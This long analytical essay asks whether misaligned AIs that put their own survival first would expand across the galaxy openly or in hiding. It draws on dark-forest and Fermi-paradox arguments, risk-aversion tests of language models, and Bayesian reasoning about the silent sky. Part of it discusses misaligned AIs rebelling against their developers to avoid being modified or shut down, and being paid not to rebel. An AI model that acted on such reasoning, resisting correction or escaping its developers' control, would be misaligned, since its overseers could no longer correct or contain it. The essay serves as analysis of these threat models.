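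A survival-first agent has the most trouble with unknown probabilities. It must choose the safer course even when the difference in risk is one in a trillion, and it might have no idea which course is safer. A slight change in its estimate of the danger at home or abroad could make it abandon a plan to fill the galaxy or begin one. Dam's threshold for outside interference poses a similar problem for a civilization deciding whether to strike. An agent with a limited aversion to death changes its plans less easily, because it can ignore a tiny difference in risk when the difference in resources is large.

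An AI could try to learn the probabilities by watching what happens to others. In the second of Ou's simulations, civilizations grow, observe strikes and apply the rule for hiding to what they have seen. They start by assuming a civilization that has been found has a 0.5 percent chance of being destroyed. That estimate makes broadcasting worthwhile, and all of them broadcast when Ou stopped them from learning. When they could learn, most of those that lasted 100 steps went into hiding. The hidden ones typically put the risk at 13 percent, while those still broadcasting still put it at 0.5 percent.

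But few newcomers lived long enough to learn. Typically only 13 percent survived their first 100 steps, and most of the others died before they had found anyone. The simulation assumes a crowded region with plenty of strikes to observe, so its figures don't measure how dangerous the real galaxy is. They do show how much the starting assumption matters, because a new AI that follows Ou's rule and has never seen a strike might expand or hide depending on a number it had to guess.

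### Whether AIs are likely to be risk-averse

Tests on current language models show that risk attitudes vary between models and that training can change them. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between sure amounts and gambles with even odds. GPT-4.1 valued a gamble with an average payoff of 10 tokens at 7.57, while the newer GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral in this test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were more cautious. When the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, all four frontier models tested became more risk-averse. Opus 5 gave up about 5 percent of the average payoff for certainty at $10 and about 15 percent at $10 million. Dhoot and colleagues trained four smaller models on a written description of a character for whom extra resources quickly lose their value. This made two of Google's Gemma models much more risk-averse but worked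 less well on two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and all four also came to prefer quicker rewards. These experiments used hypothetical choices, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves when it acts on its own. An AI can also be nearly risk-neutral about thousands of dollars and still have no use for a galaxy, so these tests provide little evidence about how it would choose when resources on that scale are at stake.

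If developers made AIs risk-averse, this could also affect which misaligned AIs got to decide about space. Thornley and MacAskill want risk-averse AIs because developers could pay a misaligned one not to rebel. It would accept even a small sum if it thought it was more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. The AIs that rebelled anyway would be those that training had failed to make cautious and any that were almost certain to win. The misaligned AIs that were free to expand would then be less cautious, on average, than all those that developers had built, and more likely to expand openly. This selection would be much weaker if nobody offered payment, because even a very risk-averse misaligned AI would have little to lose by rebelling if it expected its developers to modify it or shut it down. After rebelling, it might be just as cautious about being seen from other stars.

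## Expanding without being seen

An AI that wants more than one star system but fears being noticed could expand quietly. It could hide only while it spreads, then build openly once it is strong. It could settle the whole galaxy and stay hidden for good. Or it could send a few small probes because they take few resources, and go unnoticed without trying. These plans differ in the resources they require and in how much control the AI needs over its outposts.

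### Hiding until nobody can escape

The idea of hiding for a time came out of another answer to the Fermi paradox. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that advanced civilizations are mostly asleep. Because colder computers need less energy and the universe is cooling, a civilization that waits for the far future could do up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as much computing. One of the three pointed out a weakness in this proposal in a 2017 post on the forum LessWrong, *Hidden universal expansion*. Even a sleeping civilization should have machines at work, gathering gas and keeping stars from drifting out of their galaxies. It is hard to see why it would conceal them forever, though it might have a reason to conceal them for a while.

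An expander would have reason to hide because its targets could run away if they saw it coming. With a hundred years' warning, a civilization like ours might rush to build advanced AI, surround the Sun with solar collectors and launch ships at a large fraction of light speed. The expander might never catch them, and over billions of years of flight they might invent ways to fight back. An expander that foresaw this would delay building Dyson swarms and other large structures until it had everyone surrounded.

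How much this gains depends on speed. Suppose an AI becomes visible at the moment its first probes leave, and its expansion front moves at speed *v*. After a time *t*, the light front has a radius of *ct* and the expansion front a radius of *vt*. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the lit region that the AI has not yet reached is

1 − (*vt*)<sup>3</sup>/(*ct*)<sup>3</sup> = 1 − (*v*/*c*)<sup>3</sup>.

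A comment under the post gives this as (*v*/*c*)<sup>3</sup>, omitting the subtraction, but its figures match the correct version to within half a percentage point.

| Speed of expansion front (fraction of light speed) | Share of lit region not yet reached | Warning at 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 9,000 years |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 1,000 years |
| 0.9 | 27% | 111 years |
| 0.99 | 3% | 10 years |

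Only observers in the unreached part of the lit region can see the AI before its probes arrive. If the probes travel at half the speed of light, that part is seven-eighths of the region, so concealment could keep many civilizations from getting a warning. At 0.99 times the speed of light, it is only 3 percent, and the AI gains very little by hiding. A comment on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") uses the same fact against the visibility objection. If AIs spread almost as fast as their light, nearly everyone who could have seen one has already been overrun, and the remaining observers see no sign of any.

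The commenters disagree about which speed is realistic. One expects probes to average no more than 0.5 to 0.7 times light speed, because they have to stop and copy themselves, braking is difficult, and dust does more damage at higher speeds. Even at 0.7, probes would not have reached about two-thirds of the lit region. The post's author replies that most realistic designs would be faster than half of light speed.

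The post suggests delaying large works by "many years or decades," which is enough only for a fast expander. Suppose each outpost waits 50 years before it builds anything visible. If the front moves at 0.9 times light speed, it is 45 light-years away when construction starts. Light from the construction gains a tenth of a light-year on the front each year and catches up 450 light-years out, so nobody nearer than that gets a warning. If the front moves at a tenth of light speed, the light catches up within six light-years. To surprise everyone within 1,000 light-years, an AI that slow would have to delay visible construction in its home system for 9,000 years.

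Another commenter objects that speed matters more than stealth. A civilization that wants the stars should already be expanding as fast as it can, whatever it sees in the sky, and one that doesn't want them has no reason to react, so hiding would change nobody's behavior. This argument is convincing for rivals already expanding at full speed. But humans, for example, are not, and a visible threat might well make them start.

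The post also assumes that the targets are too weak to resist, but a hidden rival may be older and stronger than the AI. Reaching such a rival doesn't remove the danger and may alert the rival, so the shell formula leaves out some of the observers who matter most. An AI with rivals like these would hide in order to have more outposts by the time one of them attacks. If it spreads at a tenth of light speed and stays unnoticed for its first thousand years, it will have reached more than 10,000 stars. But its probes would reach a rival ten light-years away after about a century, and the AI would stay hidden only if the rival missed them.

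### Holding territory in silence

One commenter would reverse the order. At the frontier, the AI has to compete for unclaimed space, and hiding would put it at a disadvantage. Far behind the frontier, where the AI has settled, it has more to protect and more reason to hide.

*Silent cosmic rulers* (Vinding, 2024) describes civilizations that stay hidden in this way. The model is an alternative to Robin Hanson and colleagues' "grabby aliens", which visibly transform every region they take and prevent new life from arising there. Vinding's quiet expansionists spread just as widely but leave the stars looking untouched. They let life evolve and interfere only to stop a new civilization from becoming powerful enough to rival them.

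Holding a galaxy without being seen might not take much equipment. A commenter on the paper by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković imagines that whoever came first has put an inconspicuous observatory in nearly every system, each powered by a couple of gigawatts from solar panels on asteroids. In the asteroid belt, two gigawatts would take about 13 square kilometres of perfectly efficient panels. A newcomer might control its own system, but it couldn't invade one that already held a few thousand tonnes of advanced machinery, because the machinery would stop its tiny probes as they arrived.

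What the AI gives up is the starlight. It owns billions of stars and uses almost none of their output, which suits a satiable agent but not a proportional one. Critics of quiet expansion therefore doubt that anyone would have a motive for it. Vinding offers several:

- A civilization that stays thinly spread, with no great concentrations of power, may be less prone to internal conflict.
- It may want to learn from young civilizations, which requires leaving them alone.
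- It may fear other civilizations, and uncertainty about their intentions could be enough.
- Quiet may be a truce that benefits everyone, much as states leave international waters alone partly because a coalition would oppose anyone who seized them.
- Advanced minds may have motives that humans cannot think of.

Only the third reason is the dark forest argument, so an AI could expand quietly without being afraid of anyone. The last reason is weak, because unknown motives could just as easily favour visible expansion. The others are possible, but none obviously outweighs the value of a galaxy's energy to an AI that wants energy. Vinding argues that it would be a mistake to ignore the model even if it had, say, a 10 percent chance of being right given that aliens expand at all, but he does not claim that it is true.

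A second objection is that it would take only one defiant faction to expand visibly. Vinding replies that the reasons for staying quiet might convince every part of a single civilization, and a larger faction could hunt down the few that disagreed. Across civilizations, the quiet ones might be numerous enough to suppress any that began to expand visibly. Or the first civilization to expand in a region, perhaps a billion light-years across, might be quiet and impose its rule on all that came later.

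The answer about the first arrival is the strongest because it needs no agreement among strangers, but it does require the first arrival to keep control of its own factions. Defectors are harder to hunt down at the frontier, where they can flee into empty space, than in the interior, where loyal outposts already surround them. Punishment also can't undo exposure. If a faction runs a Dyson swarm for a century before the others destroy it, the light from that century keeps travelling outward.

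Even the silence Vinding describes might not be permanent. If quiet expansionists met another expanding civilization, they might no longer have a reason to hide or to leave resources unused.

### Watching without settling

Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that survival and resource gathering serve almost any goal. Hauling matter between stars takes more resources than producing things at home, so information is the resource worth collecting abroad. Other civilizations have plenty of it, but they are also the worst threat to survival. Lane therefore expects an advanced civilization to hide its home, watch everyone else in secret, and destroy any civilization that becomes more dangerous than it is interesting.

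Lane sketches a network for doing this. A civilization near the galactic centre launches 50 probes, each probe builds ten more, and the copying continues for three rounds. Travelling at an average of one percent of light speed, the probes reach the edge of the galaxy's disc in about five million years. Each settles at a site with no life and watches everything within 100 light-years, sending smaller probes to suspicious planets. A single layer over the disc needs about 250,000 probes, and three rounds give only 50,000 new ones, so a fourth round would be needed.

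But Lane thinks wide settlement is a bad idea. Finding one colony would probably reveal the others, so an empire of 100 planets would be 100 times as observable as one planet, "hence more vulnerable." However, 100 systems are also much harder to destroy than one. Lane adds that a home world gains nothing from distant colonies. That may be true of a society that wants goods delivered, but it is false of Lane's example of a paperclip-making AI, which could turn distant matter into paperclips on the spot.

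If watchers like Lane's were already in the solar system, hiding from distant telescopes would not help an AI on Earth. Lane gives AI's rapid progress as a reason for a watcher to see humanity as a coming threat, so the watcher might act before the AI had launched anything. One commenter on the sleeping-civilizations paper suggests that hidden machines would probably have to step in before superintelligence was created, and another asks why they wouldn't have diverted a meteor towards Earth centuries ago. Lane's answer would be that they had more to learn from Earth, but a watcher that put survival first would be unlikely to risk leaving humanity alone out of curiosity.

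### Small probes as backups

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects expansion to be quiet mainly because that is the economical way to do it. The paper considers civilizations whose AI can design, build and repair industry away from the home planet without biological workers. At that stage, sending a backup to another star is cheap. A 10-kilogram probe at one percent of light speed, or three million metres per second, has a kinetic energy of

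½ × 10 × (3 × 10<sup>6</sup>)<sup>2</sup> = 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules.

This is 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a perfectly efficient solar collector one kilometre square could gather near Earth in about nine hours. At one launch a year, it would take 10,000 years to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 systems Ivliev counts within 100 light-years. If every probe that arrived then built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

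Ivliev gives six motives for building outposts: to spread the risk of disaster, preserve knowledge, preserve living things, study other planets, provide spare computers and keep future options open. None of these involves hiding. The probes are hard to see because they are small, spend most of their time dormant and seldom communicate, and because their makers have no use for a whole star's energy.

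They would be harder to see than the larger probes considered earlier. Slowing one down over ten years would release about 140 kilowatts on average, roughly the power of a car engine and a ten-thousandth of what a one-tonne probe at a tenth of light speed would release. A probe of the same mass at 0.9 times light speed would need about 26,000 times as much energy to launch. So slow expansion benefits most from concealment and is also the easiest to conceal.

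But an AI that relied on slow probes for its safety would need to stay unnoticed for much longer. At one percent of light speed, a probe would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star. If a rival 1,000 light-years away noticed the AI at the start and launched a projectile at it, the AI would have reached only about 100 stars when the projectile landed, compared with 100,000 if its probes were ten times faster.

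Ivliev's argument that backups are worthwhile compares their cost with the chance of a disaster multiplied by the value of what they would save. Hidden rivals add another term. Let *x* be the chance that the backups save the civilization from a disaster, *y* the chance that they cause its destruction by attracting an attack, and *V* the value of its survival. The backups are then worth sending if

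(*x* − *y*) × *V* > cost.

Ivliev's probes would use very few resources, so whether to send them depends almost entirely on whether they would prevent more disasters than they provoke. They probably would, unless hostile rivals were common and very observant.

The paper partly replies to the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that civilizations might lose interest in spreading across the galaxy if AI made them more rational, because the usual motives are prestige and romance. That would give them a reason to stay home even if they feared no rivals. Ivliev accepts that a rational AI might refuse to build an empire but sees no reason for it to refuse to make backups.

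Because backups take so few resources and are so useful, Ivliev doubts that every old civilization able to send them would choose not to, and infers that such civilizations probably never arose within reach of the solar system. This inference relies on nobody having found their probes. But Ivliev also predicts that the probes would be small, inactive and hard to detect, and says that searches for such objects are underdeveloped, so the failure to find any is so far only weak evidence that they aren't there.

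### The discipline that silence requires

An AI that spreads has to keep every outpost hidden for as long as the policy lasts, while one that stays home has only one system to hide. Suppose it has 1,000 outposts, each equally likely to give itself away in any year and independent of the others. To have an even chance of staying hidden for a million years, each outpost must give itself away less than once in 1.4 billion years on average. If the AI hides only for a time, and each outpost needs to stay hidden for just 50 years, a rate of once in 72,000 years would give the same odds. Hiding permanently is therefore by far the most demanding of the three plans.

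A breach could be harmless if it were brief or looked natural. Small probes help, because a probe with ten kilograms of equipment can't do anything very conspicuous until it has built much more. Ivliev would limit how often probes copy themselves, inspect the copies, and keep the authority to shut any of them down. But an outpost 100 light-years away could break these rules for a century before its home learned of it, and the order to stop would take another century to arrive. Inspection and shutdown would therefore have to be handled at the outpost, by systems that stayed loyal themselves.

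Lane's watchers pose the same problem. They can respond quickly to a threat only if they are allowed to act without approval from home, and Lane allows that general-purpose AI might run them. A quarter of a million armed AIs with that freedom could be more dangerous to their maker than most of the planets they watch.

### Outposts that become rivals

Phil Torres argues in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that settling space would create the enemies people worry about meeting there. Torres assumes there are no other advanced beings in the universe. As humans spread, evolution and technology would turn them into many species with their own languages, religions and ways of thinking. These species would find it hard to understand one another and might even doubt that the others were conscious, which would lead to mutual suspicion and an arms race.

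Torres thinks no government could keep the peace between the stars, because a police force that arrived decades late would protect nobody. Deterrence would also fail, because a victim could not tell which of perhaps billions of species had attacked it. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes the conclusion of the scholarly version of the argument, that "every second of delayed colonization" is "immensely desirable."

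If Torres is right, an AI has a reason to stay home even in an empty galaxy. Unlike an ordinary hidden rival, an outpost that turned against the AI would know exactly where it was, so even perfect silence wouldn't keep the AI safe. Quiet expansion might make such a conflict more likely, since outposts that seldom communicate have fewer chances to notice and settle their differences. Narrow laser beams would let them communicate with little risk of being overheard, but their messages would still take a long time to arrive.

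*Thomas Hobbes in Space* objects that isolation should reduce conflict, because colonies that share no resources have little to fight over and no obvious reason to care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. This removes greed as a cause of war but not fear, which is the cause that matters in the dark forest. The post more convincingly points out that Torres shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely.

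*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, argues that aggression and attachment to territory are products of natural selection, and that minds that were no longer biological would lose them. An AI never had that ancestry. But suspicion can turn even peaceful parties against each other, and the reply concedes that differing goals could cause conflict without inherited aggression.

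The reply is more persuasive about distance. Message delays of minutes or hours within a solar system are trivial, and delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially for beings with long lives. Settlements would drift apart in the way Torres describes only when messages take thousands of years or more. An AI could therefore hold together settlements around nearby stars much more easily than settlements across a galaxy.

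Unlike humans, an AI can also keep its settlements alike by copying itself. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals for millions of years or longer. Storing the goals is easy, since digital error correction can keep a file intact almost indefinitely. But an AI has to learn in order to act, and if its goals are mixed up with its knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning might change them.

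Forethought suggests several safeguards. An outpost could regularly reset its AIs to a version it had already tested, and have a fresh copy of the original judge important decisions. It could have AIs that had learned less supervise those that had learned more, and it could put questions to several copies and follow the majority. If each of five copies independently had a one percent chance of having drifted, a majority would have drifted in only about one case in 100,000. But voting doesn't help if the same experience changes all the copies in the same way. An outpost very worried about this could refuse to think about unsettling ideas, or stop developing new technology, though this might leave it defenceless against a rival that had not stopped.

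Distance weakens these safeguards too. For complicated goals, Forethought prefers a central authority that interprets them for everyone, because separate interpretations could slowly diverge and lead to conflict. An outpost at another star would often have to decide before the authority's answer arrived. Forethought also assumes that the institution knows how to give AIs the goals it intends. A misaligned AI's makers did not know how, and the AI may not either. It could copy itself exactly, but it would face the same problem whenever it built a smaller mind for a probe or a smarter one to replace itself.

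Exact copies could also come into conflict if their goals refer to themselves. Forethought raises this about copies of human minds, each of which would want its own happiness. If a survival-first agent cares about the particular machine it runs on, its copy will care about a different machine, and each has a reason to fear the other. Copying itself would be safe only if it counted the survival of any copy as its own. So some of the AIs with the strongest motive to hide from strangers would also have reason not to create outposts.

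Many of these difficulties shrink if the AI wants outposts only as insurance. About ten might be enough for it to survive most attacks, and if they were within a few dozen light-years, they could stay in touch. Most could lie dormant, with little to learn and few occasions to reveal themselves. An AI that wants the whole galaxy's resources can't limit itself like this, and the more systems it takes, the more its safety depends on outposts it can't supervise.

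## What an empty-looking galaxy says about hidden rivals

How carefully an AI should hide its outposts depends partly on *R*, the probability that a hidden rival exists. Dam assumes that an agent must always allow some probability that it has missed someone, so no amount of searching can bring *R* down to zero. Hidden rivals are therefore possible in any galaxy, but the size of the danger depends on how large *R* is. The main evidence about that is that astronomers have found nobody.

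### What silence can rule out

An empty galaxy would look silent, and so would a galaxy full of rivals that hid perfectly, so silence can't help anyone choose between the two. It does count against rivals that astronomers would have seen. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect: multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of silence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With invented starting probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

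| Hypothesis | Probability before looking | Chance of silence | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 0.50 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hidden rivals | 0.10 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Visible expanders | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Seeing an empty-looking galaxy makes hidden rivals more likely, but only because it rules out visible expanders. A truly empty galaxy is still five times as likely as hidden rivals, just as it was before anyone looked. Ou acknowledges in *Dark Forest Theory* that the absence of signals can't show whether civilizations are hiding, die young or hardly ever arise.

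Verendel and Häggström found in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) that the result also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. The silence puts an upper limit only on the product of three numbers: how many planets could support life, the chance that such a planet produces a civilization like ours, and the chance that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe. A tiny value for either chance would explain the silence equally well.

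### Why one hidden rival is easier to believe in than a thousand

The table is based on the assumption that hidden rivals never make a mistake. If there are instead 100 rivals, and each has independently had a 99 percent chance of staying hidden until now, the chance that all of them have stayed hidden is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. Silence then lowers the probability of hidden rivals from 0.10 to about 0.07. With 1,000 rivals, the chance that all have stayed hidden is about 0.00004, and the probability of hidden rivals falls to about 1 in 100,000.

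This argument applies only weakly to a single rival. If it has a 99 percent chance of staying hidden, silence raises the probability of such a rival to 0.165, almost as much as if it hid perfectly. One rival somewhere in the galaxy would probably be too far away to threaten a young AI, unless it had spread. But Ivliev estimates that one civilization with small, slow probes could fill its reachable region in about ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. A single old rival could therefore be close to every star, though it would then have to keep many outposts quiet.

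The calculation for 1,000 rivals also fails if they share a reason to hide. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such a reason exists and makes every rival hide perfectly, and that otherwise they hide independently as before. The chance of silence if the rivals exist is then about 10 percent, and the probability of hidden rivals after silence is about 2 percent, some 2,000 times higher than if they were certain to hide independently.

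The dark forest argument is one candidate for the shared reason. *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World* explains the silence with the Undetectability Conjecture, which holds that practically all advanced civilizations camouflage their planets because some of the others are aggressive. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) sees no reason why many independent civilizations would all follow a rule of leaving Earth undisturbed. That objection is weaker against hiding from danger, because civilizations that didn't hide might not survive.

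Adrian Kent's *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) proposes that selection removes conspicuous civilizations, which requires no agreement among them to hide. But Kent notes that a predator that attacks a conspicuous planet may become conspicuous itself, since anyone watching the planet will notice that it has gone quiet. If every predator held back for this reason, noisy civilizations would survive and the sky would not be silent. Kent therefore expects a mixture of bold and cautious species, and claims only that selection has greatly reduced the number of conspicuous ones. Even if selection cut each rival's chance of being noticeable from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, 1,000 independent rivals would have only a 37 percent chance of all going unnoticed.

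Destroying a visible civilization doesn't remove the light it has already sent out. If hunters destroyed it 2,000 years after it became visible, distant observers could still see it for 2,000 years. If one such civilization appeared in the galaxy every million years, there would be about a 0.2 percent chance that light from one was reaching Earth now. If one appeared every year, as in an optimistic estimate that Crawford discusses, astronomers with good enough telescopes should see about 2,000 at once. Hunters could therefore keep the galaxy looking nearly empty only if visible civilizations rarely appeared.

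Other evidence might show whether civilizations are hiding or absent. Crawford revives Alexey Arkhipov's suggestion that any industry in space produces debris, and that starlight pushes the smallest specks into interstellar space. Hidden civilizations might be unable to stop this dust from drifting into the solar system, where it would have been collecting in the Moon's soil for billions of years. Finding specks of artificial alloy there would show that somebody had built things in space, but not that the builders were still alive.

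### Whether the silence needs explaining

Hiding is a useful explanation only if we would otherwise expect to see aliens. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that there was never much reason to expect aliens. They also argue that concealment would have to be extremely reliable, as the calculation for 1,000 rivals illustrates.

The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star produces a civilization. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations. The probability that it contains none is less than 10<sup>−43</sup>. If each factor is instead unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100 civilizations, but the probability of an empty galaxy rises to 21 percent, because several factors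 may be very small.

Real uncertainty is far greater, especially about how often life begins. With ranges meant to reflect current knowledge, the average estimate is 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy, yet there is a 52 percent probability that we are alone in it and a 38 percent probability that we are alone in the observable universe. The average is so high because a few of the possibilities include a very large number of civilizations.

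These figures leave out undetectable civilizations, but counting them would change little. The paper assumes that between 1 and 100 percent of civilizations are detectable, so including the rest would multiply the total by at most 100, whereas its estimates of how often life begins vary by far more than a factor of 10<sup>50</sup>. If life hardly ever begins, there are no hidden rivals either.

Silence then raises the 52 percent to between 53 and 99.6 percent, depending on the kind of silence. Finding no signals from 1,000 nearby stars barely changes it. The top figure is based on the fact that nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy, and it assumes that we would have noticed. The paper allows for "systematic failure", in which all the searches miss aliens for the same reason. A shared reason to hide would be one such failure. By the paper's formula, a 10 percent chance of systematic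 failure would lower the 99.6 percent to about 90 percent.

The same evidence lowers estimates of how often life begins more than estimates of how long civilizations last. Depending on the observation used, the paper's median estimate for the fraction of suitable planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, while its median estimate for a civilization's lifetime falls by about half at most. The Great Filter is therefore more likely to lie in our past than in anything AI might do. This conclusion would change if life turned out to begin easily, because most of the effect comes from uncertainty about how life begins.

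### Grabby aliens and quiet ones

There may also be visible expanders that we have not seen yet. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models grabby aliens. Vinding's quiet expansionists are the alternative to these. Grabby aliens expand at a steady speed, visibly change every region they take, prevent new civilizations from arising there, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them.

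The case for grabby aliens starts from how early humanity appeared. Suppose that life must complete several hard steps before it produces a civilization, and that each would usually take much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within time *T* is then proportional to *T<sup>n</sup>*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of success. Some small stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, nearly all civilizations should arise in the distant future, which would make humanity extremely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that finds itself in empty space must arise before then.

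Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light. *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens* explains that humans see none of them because they expand so fast that most of those close enough to be seen would already have reached Earth, and humans would not be here to look.

The zero for visible expanders in the earlier table was therefore too strict. If visible expanders existed and observers like us still had an even chance of seeing none, then after seeing none we should give visible expanders a probability of 0.25 and hidden rivals 0.125. Hiding would be of little use against a grabby civilization, but Hanson and colleagues do not expect humanity's descendants to meet one for 200 million to 2 billion years.

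The model is discouraging for anyone hoping to find quiet civilizations. It assumes that each grabby civilization grows out of a quiet one, and that only some quiet ones make the change. Grabby civilizations are rare, perhaps one per million galaxies, so quiet ones must vastly outnumber them for any to be nearby. The ratio would have to exceed 10,000 to 1 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilization had ever existed in our galaxy. If quiet civilizations last a million years, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million to 1 for us to expect one that is active now. The lower ratio would be enough for a hidden AI that never died.

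This ratio also gives the chance that a civilization becomes grabby. At 10,000 to 1, something stops all but one in 10,000 from spreading visibly. In a Twitter poll by a co-author of the paper, the median answer about humanity's prospects implied a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. At that ratio, the expected number of other civilizations in the galaxy's whole history is less than 1/4,000.

A supporter of the dark forest argument could reply that fear and hunters keep the ratio of quiet to grabby civilizations high. The grabby aliens model can't rule this out, because it treats the ratio as unknown. It also assumes that quiet civilizations have little effect on the cosmos and never stop a grabby one, but hidden hunters would try to stop them. But if grabby aliens do explain why humans are early, it is inconsistent to expect hidden rivals in this galaxy and also think that a typical civilization has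 a good chance of spreading visibly.

### Whether our own existence favours quiet expanders

Vinding argues that our existence is evidence for quiet expansionists. They let life evolve in their territory, whereas grabby aliens stop new civilizations from arising, so a universe of quiet expansionists would contain more observers like us.

Whether this is evidence depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist. Under the self-indication assumption, we should weight each hypothesis by the number of observers like us that it predicts. If quiet expansion would leave 50 civilizations at our stage in some region and grabby expansion would leave 5, our existence multiplies the odds of quiet expansion over grabby expansion by ten.

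Under the self-sampling assumption, people should instead reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers in the actual universe. This does not make universes with more observers more likely, but it can help us estimate where in the universe we are. If both kinds of expander exist, and nine-tenths of civilizations at our stage live in quiet territory, we have a 90 percent chance of living there too.

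The self-indication assumption can overwhelm the other evidence. Suppose that an otherwise empty galaxy contains one civilization like ours and a galaxy with hidden rivals contains 100. With the starting probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 from the earlier table, the probability of hidden rivals rises to 95 percent if they hide perfectly. But the assumption would equally favour a galaxy with 100 civilizations that could never leave home and so would endanger no one. Vinding acknowledges that the argument compares only a few simple models, and that it is hard to know how much weight such reasoning deserves.

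The self-sampling version depends on who belongs to the group. Vinding counts only observers in civilizations at about our stage. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* points out that if the group includes all observers, most of them probably live in large expanding civilizations, so it is puzzling that we do not. Perhaps only members of small civilizations wonder about this, but according to the paper, that probably doesn't remove the puzzle. An expander consisting of one AI with few minds would avoid the puzzle because it would add few observers.

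One also cannot simply add Vinding's argument to Hanson's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* notes that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption. Hanson and colleagues say that the self-indication assumption would instead favour higher ratios of quiet to grabby civilizations, in direct proportion to the ratio. A ratio of 10,000 would get about 4,000 times as much extra weight as a ratio of 2.5, which would offset much of the model's pessimistic result about quiet civilizations.

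### What Earth's survival rules out

Smith argues more directly that humanity's survival is evidence against hidden killers. Advanced civilizations that could inspect every star, and wanted to destroy every other civilization, would already have found humans, who are neither advanced nor well hidden.

How much this rules out depends on what provokes a rival. Light from Earth must reach the rival before it can respond, and its strike can travel back no faster than light. A rival could therefore have struck Earth by now only if its distance in light-years is at most half the number of years since the provocation began.

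| What provokes the rival | When Earth began to show it | Farthest rival that could already have struck |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in the air | More than 2 billion years ago | Anywhere in the galaxy |
| Industrial pollution | About 1850 | About 90 light-years |
| Television broadcasts | 1940s | About 40 light-years |
| Expansion to other stars | Not yet | None |

Earth's survival therefore seems to count against ancient rivals that destroy living planets anywhere in the galaxy, and against ancient civilizations that take planets for their own use. Crawford calculates that, if civilizations are common, they should have an average head start of 2.5 billion years on humanity, yet nobody has taken over Earth. But our survival is very weak evidence against rivals that attack only technology. Fewer than a thousand of the galaxy's hundred billion stars lie within 40 light-years, and a rival there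 might not have noticed the broadcasts. Our survival is no evidence against rivals that attack only expanding AIs, since Earth has not yet produced such an AI.

Another problem with the argument from survival is that only survivors can observe their past. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with the probability of a catastrophe and the probability of surviving one. Suppose that half of 100 planets suffer a catastrophe, and only one in ten of those still produces observers. If all the other planets produce observers, 55 planets have them, and only 5 of those have a catastrophe in their past. Observers on those 55 planets might put the risk at 9 percent when it was really 50 percent. If nobody ever survived a catastrophe, no observer would find any trace of one in their planet's past, however common catastrophes were.

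Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid this bias by using Earth's formation date, which is relatively late in the universe's history. They concluded that planet-destroying catastrophes from outside happen less than once in a billion years. But a reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objects that if catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time doesn't depend on when it formed. The date would matter only if the same catastrophes had also kept planets from forming. Vacuum decay might prevent planets from forming, but hunters who strike only after life appears would not, so the limit does not apply to them.

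*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) disputes this bias, arguing that estimates based on the historical record are not biased merely because some catastrophes would have left nobody to observe them. This matters for Vinding's argument too. Suppose that hunters let only one living planet in a thousand reach our stage. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence would make such hunters a thousand times less likely relative to a peaceful galaxy with as many living planets. Anyone who uses this assumption to support quiet expansionists must therefore also treat Earth's survival as strong evidence against rivals that kill living planets. In the AI's risk estimate, the assumption raises *R*, the chance that a hidden rival exists, but lowers *S*, the chance that the rival strikes what it finds.

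Other planets offer evidence without this problem, because humans can observe them whether or not life there was destroyed. If astronomers found that planets with oxygen and other signs of life were common, hunters could not be destroying most of them. Crawford suggests that finding many rich biospheres with no sign of technology might hint at hidden civilizations, but it would also fit a Great Filter between complex life and technology.

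### Whether hiding AIs could explain the silent sky

The dark forest argument answers the visibility objection, that astronomers would see misaligned AIs spreading, only if all of the following are true:

1. Civilizations arise often enough for the silence to need an explanation.
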